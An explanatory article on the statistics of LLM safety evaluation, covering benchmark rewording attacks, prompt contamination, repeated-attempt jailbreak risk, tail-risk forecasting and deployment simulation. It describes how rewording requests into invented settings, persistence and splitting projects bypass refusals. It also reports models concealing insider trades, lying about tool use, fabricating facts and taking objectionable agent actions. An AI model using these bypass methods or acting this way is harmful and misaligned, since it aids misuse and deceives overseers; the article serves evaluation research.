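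In the talk *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, Addepalli (2025) concluded that safety training generalises partly. The average refusal rates fit that description better than the 89% does. GPT-4o refused more than 96% of the related questions, although few requests got a safe response in every wording.

### AdvBench and HarmBench without their telltale words

*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) reports a much larger effect for AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the most widely used sets of harmful requests. Golchin and Wetter first examined the prompts. Both work at Labelbox, which sells data to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in the quality of public datasets.

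Golchin and Wetter found that the prompts rely heavily on wording that makes the harmful purpose obvious, such as "steal" and "without getting caught". They argue that real attackers seldom reveal their intent so openly. The prompts are also repetitive. Golchin and Wetter scored the similarity of each pair of prompts, with 1 as the maximum, and counted a prompt as duplicated if it scored above a threshold with any other. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts were duplicated. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. HarmBench was less repetitive, with 16% of its prompts duplicated at 0.85.

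For their own tests, they kept one prompt from each group of near-copies, using a threshold of 0.9. This left 207 AdvBench prompts and widened the Hoeffding margin of error from 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points.

Golchin and Wetter then had GPT-5.1 rewrite each request so that it no longer contained the telltale words and took place in an invented setting. They sent both versions to ten models, nine of which came out in 2024 or 2025. The table gives violation rates on the original requests and after one rewording:

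| Model | AdvBench, original | AdvBench, reworded | HarmBench, original | HarmBench, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9% | 82.6% | 11.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 95.7% | 0.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.4% | 79.7% | 8.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 81.2% | 0.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.0% | 89.4% | 5.0% | 79.5% |
| Grok 4 | 17.9% | 90.8% | 36.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.1% | 91.8% | 14.0% | 80.5% |
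| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.3% | 92.3% | 21.5% | 81.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.5% | 87.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.5% | 85.0% | 4.5% | 78.5% |
| Average | 3.9% | 87.5% | 10.6% | 79.1% |

On StrongREJECT, a third set of requests that had played no part in designing the method, the average rose from 3.5% to 88.1%.

The original scores were also poor predictors of which models would do best after rewording. Gemini 2.5 Flash tied for the lowest violation rate on the original AdvBench requests and had the highest rate on the reworded ones. The same happened to GPT-4o on HarmBench.

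### Whether the intent stayed the same

Golchin and Wetter instructed GPT-5.1 to preserve the intent of each request when rewording it. GPT-4o described the harmful aim of each original request. A response to the reworded version counted as a violation only if GPT-5.1 judged it unsafe with respect to that aim and judged its details practical in the real world. Golchin and Wetter relied on this grading to catch rewordings that had changed the aim, because responses to those were supposed to get a safer rating.

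GPT-5.1 therefore graded responses to prompts it had written, so the same misunderstanding could affect both the writing and the grading. Three human experts also graded 100 responses, and GPT-5.1 agreed with their majority verdict on safety in 90% of cases and on practicality in 94%. Any two of the experts agreed with each other on safety only 82% of the time and on practicality 77% of the time. This comparison checked the grading of responses, but not whether the reworded prompts were equivalent to the originals.

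Grading errors can't explain the whole increase. Even if half the violations on reworded AdvBench prompts were graded wrongly, the average rate would still be about 44%, more than ten times the rate on the originals. The results are good evidence that these models gave out harmful material when a request came in an invented setting.

It is less clear why they did. Golchin and Wetter attribute the original refusals largely to the telltale words, but their rewrites changed the words and the setting together. A full experiment would need four versions of each request, and their AdvBench averages cover only two:

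| | Telltale words kept | Telltale words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 3.9% | Not tested |
| Invented setting | Not tested | 87.5% |

The setting makes the prompt more ambiguous than the original, because a novelist or game designer might send a similar one for an innocent reason. The prompt may therefore be harder for a model to judge even if nobody tuned the model to AdvBench, so the increase does not measure how far developers have tuned their models to public tests.

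Other experiments made smaller changes to prompts and found smaller effects. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, studied eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. In harmful prompts that a model had refused, they replaced one word that named the harm with a milder synonym. The refusal rate fell by 8 to 23 points, depending on the model. The measured harmfulness of the responses rose by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, so many of the new non-refusals were harmless. A change in wording can therefore lower the refusal rate much more than it raises the violation rate.

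Changing a prompt's wording can also raise refusals. When Zhang and colleagues added an unrelated harmful word to the end of 130 harmful prompts that all eight models had answered, refusals rose by 10 to 49 points. A test that uses many such words can therefore make a model look safer than a test that makes the same requests in plainer language.

Preserving intent was difficult even when changing only one word. The replacement method worked for only 64% of the harmful prompts. For about a quarter, no synonym kept the meaning without also suggesting harm. Two language models checked the meaning of the replacements, but no people did. A single word may matter most in the prompts that had no usable synonym, and the experiment couldn't measure its effect there.

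*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model still refused every AdvBench prompt that had no trigger words, and that a weaker model refused 59% of those prompts and 66% of the ones with trigger words. Most of Golchin and Wetter's models were larger, so the two sets of results can't be subtracted from one another. But these experiments suggest that removing trigger words would explain only part of an 84-point increase, and that the invented setting and other changes explain much of the rest.

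Training can nevertheless tie refusals to particular wording. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), researchers trained Llama models to refuse harmful requests, then removed the harmful parts from those requests and tested the models on what remained. One resulting prompt was about legally retrieving documents from an office filing cabinet. The models refused many of these harmless prompts, but refused less often the more the researchers changed the wording from that of the training requests. Because the researchers knew what was in the refusal training, their test gives more direct evidence of a link to wording than a test of a commercial model can.

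### A published prompt on which some models do worse

In *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*, Henselmans and Libert (2026) describe a case in which contamination may have made a model look worse than it is, whereas the usual concern is that it could make a model look better. They used a scenario published by other researchers in November 2023 in which a model is under pressure to trade shares on inside information. In the original study, GPT-4 often made the illegal trade and then concealed the reason for it.

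Henselmans and Libert, of the Aithos Foundation, wrote 200 variants of the published prompt that kept its meaning. Fifty were much shorter, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. They ran each prompt 100 times on each of eight models, so the variants alone produced 20,000 results per model.

Qwen 3 made the trade in about 31% of runs with the exact published prompt and at similar rates with variants of about the same length. It almost never did with much shorter or much longer variants. Llama 3.3 made the trade in more than 85% of runs with the published prompt and almost never with much shorter ones. Its rate on the other variants was lower than on the published prompt but varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time.

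An evaluator who used only the published prompt would have concluded that Qwen 3 fails on nearly a third of such requests, although it refused almost all of the much shorter and much longer versions. Henselmans and Libert suggest that the two models may have seen the prompt in training, because their training data are more recent than its publication, but they did not show that either had. Training on text about the scenario could also expose a model to accounts of GPT-4 making the trade, which could teach it to continue the story in the same way.

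There are at least three other explanations. One is that the original researchers may have published this prompt because it was good at producing misconduct, in which case most changes to it would lower the violation rate. Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, the full write-up of the study, raises a similar possibility because some older models also failed most often near the published prompt, including Claude Haiku 3, which should not have been trained on it.

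A much shorter version may also be an easier test, even if the forbidden act is the same, because it has less room for the details that put the model under pressure. This would explain why Qwen 3 did about as badly on variants of similar length as on the exact text. With 100 runs, the margin of error around Qwen 3's 31% is about nine points, so a small effect of the exact wording could have gone unnoticed.

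Finally, some models react strongly to details that have nothing to do with publication. Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025), in *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, tested an insider-trading scenario with small changes to its wording and format. For Llama 3.3, DeepSeek 3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2, violation rates differed by 70 to 88 percentage points between the lowest and highest variants. Changing the company's name alone raised Llama 3.3's rate from 43% to 88%. A new company name doesn't alter the request, so this result largely avoids the problem of whether rewording preserves intent. It also means that a rate of 85% on one prompt is not unusual enough for Llama 3.3 to need a special explanation.

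To test for contamination directly, researchers could train two copies of a small model on the same data, one with the published scenario and one without it. They could also write a new scenario with equally strong pressure, keep it private, and check whether violations peak around its original wording too. If so, something other than exposure in training could explain the published scenario's peak.

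Claude Sonnet 4's refusals depended on the kind of rewording. It did not make the trade in any of the 200 variants, which all paraphrased one scenario, but its violation rate on StrongREJECT rose from 1.0% to 74.0% after Golchin and Wetter rewrote the requests to take place in invented settings.

### Sampling wordings as well as requests

More runs of the same prompt don't remove the uncertainty due to its wording. Suppose a model's violation rates on different wordings of one request have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. With a single randomly chosen wording, the 95% margin of error for the request's average rate is about 59 points, however many times the evaluator runs that wording. With 25 independent wordings and enough runs of each, the margin falls to about 12 points. Even then, the estimate applies only to that request. Henselmans and Libert's 200 variants all reword one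 scenario, so they can't support a violation rate for financial crime in general.

An evaluator estimating an average over many kinds of misuse usually learns more from 1,000 different requests than from 50 requests each worded 20 ways. The evaluator can add a smaller set of paired rewordings to measure how sensitive the model is to style.

Developers also change their test prompts when a test becomes too easy. Claude Opus 4.5 responded harmlessly to 99.78% of the harmful requests in Anthropic's standard test, which Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* calls saturated. In February 2026, Anthropic added what it described as higher-difficulty assessments for Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5, released that July, kept high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests. That result doesn't show how the model would respond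 if the same requests were reworded.

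## Rare failures and users who search for them

When a model passes nearly every test prompt, the remaining risk lies in failures too rare for the test to catch. These failures matter more after release, because a popular model receives far more requests than any test contains and some users keep trying until they get what they want.

### What a clean result proves

A model with a true violation rate of p commits no violations on n independent prompts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with such a clean result at 95% confidence solves

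(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The solution is roughly −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n, which gives the 0.3% limit already mentioned for 1,000 prompts. For the 12,000 prompts in AILuminate's official set, the limit is 0.025%, or up to 250 failures per million similar requests. Hoeffding's looser bound would allow about 12,400 failures per million.

Medicine has used this rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend it to surgeons who read about an operation with a complication rate of zero.

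The rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A model with a true rate of 0.005%, a fifth of the limit, would get a clean result on 12,000 prompts 55% of the time, and a model that never fails would always get one. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule can make a side effect nobody has observed look more common than it is. A developer who multiplies 0.025% by a million expected requests therefore gets an upper limit on the number of failures.

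The ceiling also depends on the prompts being independent and the judge being reliable. If the 12,000 prompts were 20 wordings each of 600 requests, and all wordings of a request succeeded or failed together, the ceiling would be 3/600, or 0.5%. If the prompts were independent but the judge missed one violation in ten, the ceiling would rise from 0.025% to 0.028%.

Showing that a model's failure rate is very low requires a very large test. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 conversations, enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the true rate is 0.003%. Supporting a claim that a model fails less than once in a million requests would take three million prompts without a failure.

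### Many attempts at one request

A violation rate is an average over requests, and evaluators often send each request only once. A persistent user can send the same request many times and needs only one harmful answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For a model that responds safely 99.9% of the time, p is 0.001. A user then has a 1% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, 9.5% within 100, about 63% within 1,000 and 95% within 3,000. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked the formula against records of repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 HarmBench requests. The formula fit each request well, but for most models the average success rate over all requests rose much more slowly with the number of attempts, because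 the models very rarely answered a few of the requests.

Attempts at the same request share its difficulty, so someone who knows only the average rate can't treat them as independent. All four models in this table have an average violation rate of 0.1%:

| How the model fails | Chance of success in 1,000 attempts at one random request | Chance of success with 1,000 different random requests |
|---|---|---|
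| On every request, 0.1% of the time | 63% | 63% |
| On one request in 10, 1% of the time | 10% | 63% |
| On one request in 100, 10% of the time | 1% | 63% |
| On one request in 1,000, every time | 0.1% | 63% |

In the last two rows, persistence hardly helps a user unless they will accept an answer to any harmful request. A test that sends each request once can't distinguish the four models.

Dependence between attempts can also help the user. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 wordings gets a harmful answer. A wording picked at random works 0.1% of the time, but a user who never repeats a failed wording is certain to succeed within 1,000 attempts. So an average rate of 0.1% is compatible with any probability of success from 0.1% to 100% after 1,000 attempts.

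### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Evaluators can learn how failures vary between requests by repeating each request a moderate number of times. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests with at least one violation in N attempts is then approximately

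1 − C · N^(−α)

for large N. The constants C and α come from the fitted curve, and α is small when many requests are very hard to get answered, so that the share rises slowly.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests for which at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed. Over 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which puts each request's measured success rate into the formula for repeated attempts, was off by 12.04 points.

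The simpler method assumes that a request with no violations in 100 attempts will never produce one. But a request with a true violation rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing no violations in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance of producing at least one in 1,000.

Some requests may never succeed. Feng and colleagues describe a version of the formula for this case, in which the share levels off below 100%. However, 100 attempts aren't enough to distinguish a request that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, so it is hard to estimate where the share levels off.

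The results also show that the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one attack was less successful than another on the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth. Comparing defences on single attempts could similarly favour the one that is weaker against persistent users.

### Average and worst case on the same requests

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT. It compared each model's single most likely response to a request with 10,000 sampled responses to the same request.

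| Model | Requests with a harmful single response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For many of the requests, Llama-3.1-8B had a low but nonzero probability of giving a harmful response, so the 74% in the second column is not how often it gives one.

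So many samples also give the judge many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response to 63% of requests even if the model never failed. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that such errors were much rarer. The judge flagged at least one of that model's responses to 17.9% of requests. Even if every flag was a mistake, that implies random errors in only about one response in 50,000. Unless the judge made more errors with the other models, false alarms can't explain most of the 74%.

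Taking 10,000 samples per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues developed a method that needs fewer. They alter a copy of the model to give harmful responses more often, sample from it, and correct for the change with importance weighting, applied to responses instead of prompts. A harmful response that is 1,000 times as likely in the altered model as in the original counts as one thousandth of a violation. The method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, but it requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have.

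They also used it to measure the effect of wording. They had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, and found that the probability of a harmful response could change by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the most effective paraphrase raised that probability from about one in a million to 19%.

### Forecasting the worst of many more prompts

An evaluator can test a few thousand prompts, but a released model may receive billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to estimate the worst case among many more prompts than the test contains. Their method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

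They start from each prompt's elicitation probability, p, which is the probability that the model's response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two prompts may both get a refusal on the first try, yet have elicitation probabilities of one in a million and one in a hundred. Measuring p shows how close the test came to a failure even if none occurred. The evaluator

1. estimates p for each of m test prompts;
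2. converts it into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises;
3. takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ;
4. extends the line to the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, where n is the expected number of prompts after release;
5. converts that score back into a probability.

Setting S equal to 1/n gives the forecast score and the corresponding probability:

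Q_ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Q_p(n) = exp(−exp(−Q_ψ(n)))

The slope a is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores. The formula implies that every tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q_p(n) by the same factor. Suppose that one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.0001%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.01%. The exponent then goes from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, a factor of two thirds, and the line continues as follows:

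| Number of prompts (n) | Elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds | How the evaluator gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

Sampling one response to each of the 1,000 prompts would probably reveal no violations, but the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 prompts could produce a violation in more than 1% of attempts.

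Jones and colleagues call this maximum the worst-query risk. From the same curve, they also forecast the share of prompts with an elicitation probability above a chosen threshold, and the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of n prompts once. The last of these, the aggregate risk, can be high even if no single prompt is likely to succeed:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

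The forecasts were tested on prompts written by a language model, 100,000 for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Up to 1,000 of these prompts were used to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000.

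The new method's estimates were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it when a developer is deciding whether to release a model. The new method underestimated it in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

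Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computing than sampling and judging full responses. In a smaller experiment with sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. Jones and colleagues did not test forecasts for millions or billions of prompts, because checking them would have been too expensive.

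### What "unseen" prompts have in common with the test

The forecasts assume that prompts after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues state this assumption, and their experiments satisfy it because one generator produced both the test and deployment prompts for each substance. The high success rate is therefore evidence that the forecasts extrapolate to more prompts from the same distribution, but not that they extrapolate to prompts from a different one.

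Angell and colleagues combined the same approach with their probability estimates, which take less computation. They made a forecast from a random 30% of 7,725 paraphrases, and it closely matched the worst-case risk in the other 70%. But they did not keep the 25 versions of each request together, so the experiment mainly tested forecasts for new wordings of requests already used to make the forecast. Holding out whole requests or, as in leave-one-dataset-out, whole sources would have been a harder test.

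*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a way to train AI agents so that their worst case in deployment is easier to forecast from a small set of tasks. During training, the method repeatedly divides tasks at random into a small set for fitting the forecast and a large set that simulates deployment. Because both sets come from the same source, this training doesn't by itself make the forecast reliable when people change how they use the agent.

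### When misuse responds to the safeguards

A fixed use distribution does not depend on the system. For example, people who ask a chatbot about a medicine may send much the same questions whichever version they use. An evaluator can estimate the failure rate on such prompts from a fair sample and expect it to hold until people's needs change.

People who want harmful help have a reason to change their prompts when a safeguard blocks them. Suppose a model refuses all harmful requests except those in one unusual style, which it answers half the time. If 0.1% of harmful requests are in that style, the violation rate is 0.05%. If users learn that the style works and 20% of harmful requests use it, the rate rises to 10%, although the model responds to each prompt as before.

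The original estimate of 0.05% and the 50% failure rate for that style were both correct, but only the second still holds after the change. Developers can therefore keep their results accurate for longer by reporting failure rates for each kind of prompt, but this doesn't help with a style missing from the test. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also warns that deliberate changes in prompts can make rare failures much more common.

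Adaptive testing has found defences weaker than fixed tests suggested, including the misuse detectors examined in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025). Such a test measures what a searcher with a given amount of time, skill and access can find. It doesn't give a violation rate for ordinary traffic. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and can miss others because the searcher looked in the wrong place.

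The 3/n rule is also limited when users search for failures. If only one prompt in ten million gets a harmful answer, a random test of 12,000 prompts will almost certainly find none. That result is good evidence about users who send similar prompts without searching, but weak evidence about whether someone who searches will find the harmful answer.

### Misuse spread over harmless-looking requests

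A user may also divide a harmful project into questions that each look harmless. If the model answers 30 such questions and a judge correctly marks every response as acceptable, the violation rate is zero, even if the answers together helped the user complete the project. More prompts or a more accurate judge would not reveal the problem, because the test scores each response separately.

Brown and colleagues designed a benchmark that scores the completed task instead. Its main measure is misuse uplift, which is how much more someone can do with a model than without it. If simulated users complete 20% of the tasks without the model and 50% with it, the uplift is 30 percentage points.

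Uplift is measurable only on tasks that are neither too easy nor impossible. Brown and colleagues therefore had a language model write 4,800 candidate questions and kept those that met three conditions:

- several capable models agreed on the answer, so the question was probably answerable;
- a safety-trained model refused it;
- weaker models usually got it wrong, so a user would need better help.

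Only 50 biology questions remained, about 1% of the candidates. A score on so few questions has a margin of error of up to 19 points. The filtering also introduces selection bias, because some questions passed only because the weaker models happened to answer them wrong. Uplift measured against those original answers would therefore be too high, so evaluators need to run the weaker models again on the chosen questions.

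The benchmark also tests whether a detector can recognise a harmful user from a history of 10 to 400 requests. This can reveal patterns that no single prompt shows, but it assumes the company can link all of a person's requests, even across separate conversations.

When the unit is the user, the share of harmful users in the test matters. Suppose a detector flags 90% of harmful users and 1% of harmless ones. If half the users in a test are harmful, about 99% of those it flags will be harmful. If one user in 10,000 is harmful after release, a million users will include 100 harmful ones, and the detector will flag 90 of them along with about 10,000 harmless users. Fewer than 1% of the flagged users will be harmful, even though the detector's error rates are the same.

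## Predicting failure rates from real conversations

A company that runs a chatbot has records of what people ask it, and these are the closest thing it has to a sample of the use distribution for its next model. OpenAI now replays such conversations with new models before release, a method it calls deployment simulation. This narrows the distribution gap for everyday failures but helps less with misuse, because people seeking harmful help account for a small part of ordinary traffic and may change their requests when the model changes.

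### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method in five steps. The developer

1. picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, keeps each conversation up to that message (the prefix), and deletes the rest;
2. has the new model write the next reply to each prefix, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product;
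3. searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet;
4. fixes the instructions for an automated grader, measures how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs, and records these rates as the forecast;
5. runs the same grader on real conversations after release and compares the rates with the forecast.

Let X be the new model and Y the current one. The grader flags a share r(X→Y) of X's replies to prefixes from Y's conversations, and a share r(X) of X's replies once X is in use. The developer uses r(X→Y) to forecast r(X).

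A random sample of real conversations has the same distribution as recent use, because nobody writes the prompts or selects them for difficulty. In the earlier example, 30% of harmful requests belonged to families that the developer's test did not cover. A random sample would include those families in their true proportion, even if the developer didn't know they existed. The remaining gap between predicted and actual failure rates comes from changes in what people ask and from differences between the simulation and the real product.

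The forecast would still be biased if the developer trained the new model on the sampled conversations. This is a risk because the users had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

### Four releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after automatically removing identifying details. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 11 categories of harmful content, such as help with violent crime, and nine of misaligned behaviour, such as inventing the results of a search. They forecast the rates of all 20 for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, and made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts retrospectively.

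They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One assumes each rate will be the same as it was for the previous model. The other uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI reports results on these prompts in its system cards, but they exist for only nine of the harmful-content categories.

These nine categories give 27 comparisons over three changes of model. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and the challenging prompts did so in seven. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremism, where they gave no prediction because every model had a violation rate of 0%. Without those three comparisons, the simulation would have been right in nine of ten and the challenging prompts in seven. In the 14 comparisons with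 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the challenging prompts nine times. The simulation was therefore better only for the larger changes, which matter most, but this advantage rests on few cases.

The challenging prompts were also misleading about how much models had improved. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the violation rate on prompts about non-violent crime fell from 7.7% to zero. In real use, the grader flagged 13.2 replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 11.4 for GPT-5.4, a difference that could be due to chance. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, violations on prompts about violent crime halved, but the rate in real use rose from 19.7 to 24.9 per 100,000.

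Tuning to the test distribution could produce this pattern, because developers would naturally target prompts on which old models failed. Williams and colleagues did not test that explanation. Selection could also contribute, as with the jailbreaks that attackers wrote to break older models.

### How close the forecasts came

Across all the forecasts, the median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast of 15 or 6.7 is wrong by that factor. This table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000:

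| Category | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Simulation's forecast | Estimate from challenging prompts | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | None | 206.8 |
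| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | None | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | None | 35.2 |

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast a rate 21 times too low. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given an estimate about three times too low.

Before seeing the results, Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the assumption of unchanged rates. Their measure was the negative log-likelihood, which is large when a forecast makes the observed count improbable. If the forecast rate is p and the grader flags K of N replies, the loss is

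−[K · ln p + (N − K) · ln(1 − p)] / N

The simulation had a lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher, so the results did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). It did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the nine categories with smaller changes, Williams and colleagues found that errors built into the simulation were often larger than the real change.

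The measure gives common failures more weight, since the same proportional error adds about ten times as much to the loss when the failure is ten times as common. Fabricated facts, which the simulation underestimated by a factor of 2.5, therefore raised its average loss more than calculator hacking did. Without that category, the simulation would have had the lower average loss. The failed hypothesis is thus only weak evidence that the method is useless, but it shows that a developer can't assume a simulation will improve on last month's figures.

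The timing also weakens the case for the method. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. Afterward they made the simulation more realistic, registered new forecasts on 20 April, and looked at the real rates the next day. The March forecasts did not significantly beat either simpler method. The April forecasts clearly beat the challenging prompts (p = 0.006), but Williams and colleagues then found two errors in the comparison figures, and correcting them helped the simpler methods. Because they made these corrections after seeing the outcomes, they don't treat the final result against the challenging prompts (p = 0.047) as confirmation.

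The grader's mistakes would affect both the forecast and the rate measured after release, so the two could agree closely while both were far too high. One false alarm per 10,000 harmless replies would account for most of the 15.9 flags per 100,000 for violent wrongdoing. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had validated for its system cards, but agreement between forecast and outcome doesn't show that the graders are accurate.

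### Changed conversations or an artificial environment

A forecast can miss because people ask the new model different things or because the simulation differs from the real product. Once the new model is in use, the developer can separate these causes by replaying the new model's own conversations with the new model. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4. In ratios, the full error is the product of two parts:

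r(X→Y) / r(X) = [r(X→Y) / r(X→X)] × [r(X→X) / r(X)]

Both rates in the first bracket are simulated with the same model, so only the conversations differ. The second bracket compares simulated and real replies in conversations from the same period, so it isolates the effect of the artificial environment.

Suppose the forecast is 10 flags per 100,000, a replay of the new model's own conversations gives 12, and the real rate is 30. The change in conversations made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.2, the environment by a factor of 2.5, and both together by a factor of 3. If the two errors had pointed in opposite directions, they would have partly cancelled, and the forecast could have looked accurate even if both errors were large.

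For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software used to generate replies and the real product's, which OpenAI has since fixed. Changes in the conversations had little effect, which is encouraging, but this result applies to successive versions of one chatbot. Williams and colleagues warn that it isn't evidence about a model that can suddenly do much more than the last.

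Usage also changes while a model is in service. In the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more within one model's time in service than between neighbouring models, although system prompt updates may explain some of that. Williams and colleagues drew prefixes from long periods and concluded that the most recent conversations might have worked better.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their behaviour depends on files, websites and other things outside the conversation. Testing an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model invent the response to each action. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. Another model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. At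 first it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could use the original conversation, a copy of the code, a database of past responses and read-only network access.

OpenAI has since used such simulations in its system cards. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reported that about one in 400 coding tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol led to an action that a reasonable user would strongly object to. For the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks with both models. The monitor flagged 34 serious actions by GPT-6 Astra (0.063%) and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%).

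The second simulation gave GPT-5.6 Sol roughly half its earlier rate. The two rates are hard to compare because OpenAI changed the monitor's categories between the two system cards, and the tasks may also have differed. Comparing the models on the same tasks with the same monitor avoids this problem, and the difference between 34 and 73 is too large to be due to chance. But this comparison was made within the simulation and does not measure the rate in real use.

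### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators, who can't replay private conversations, can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its makers offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish what they wrote. Sheahan and Carroll had recent OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the models' rates of misbehaviour with those in ChatGPT.

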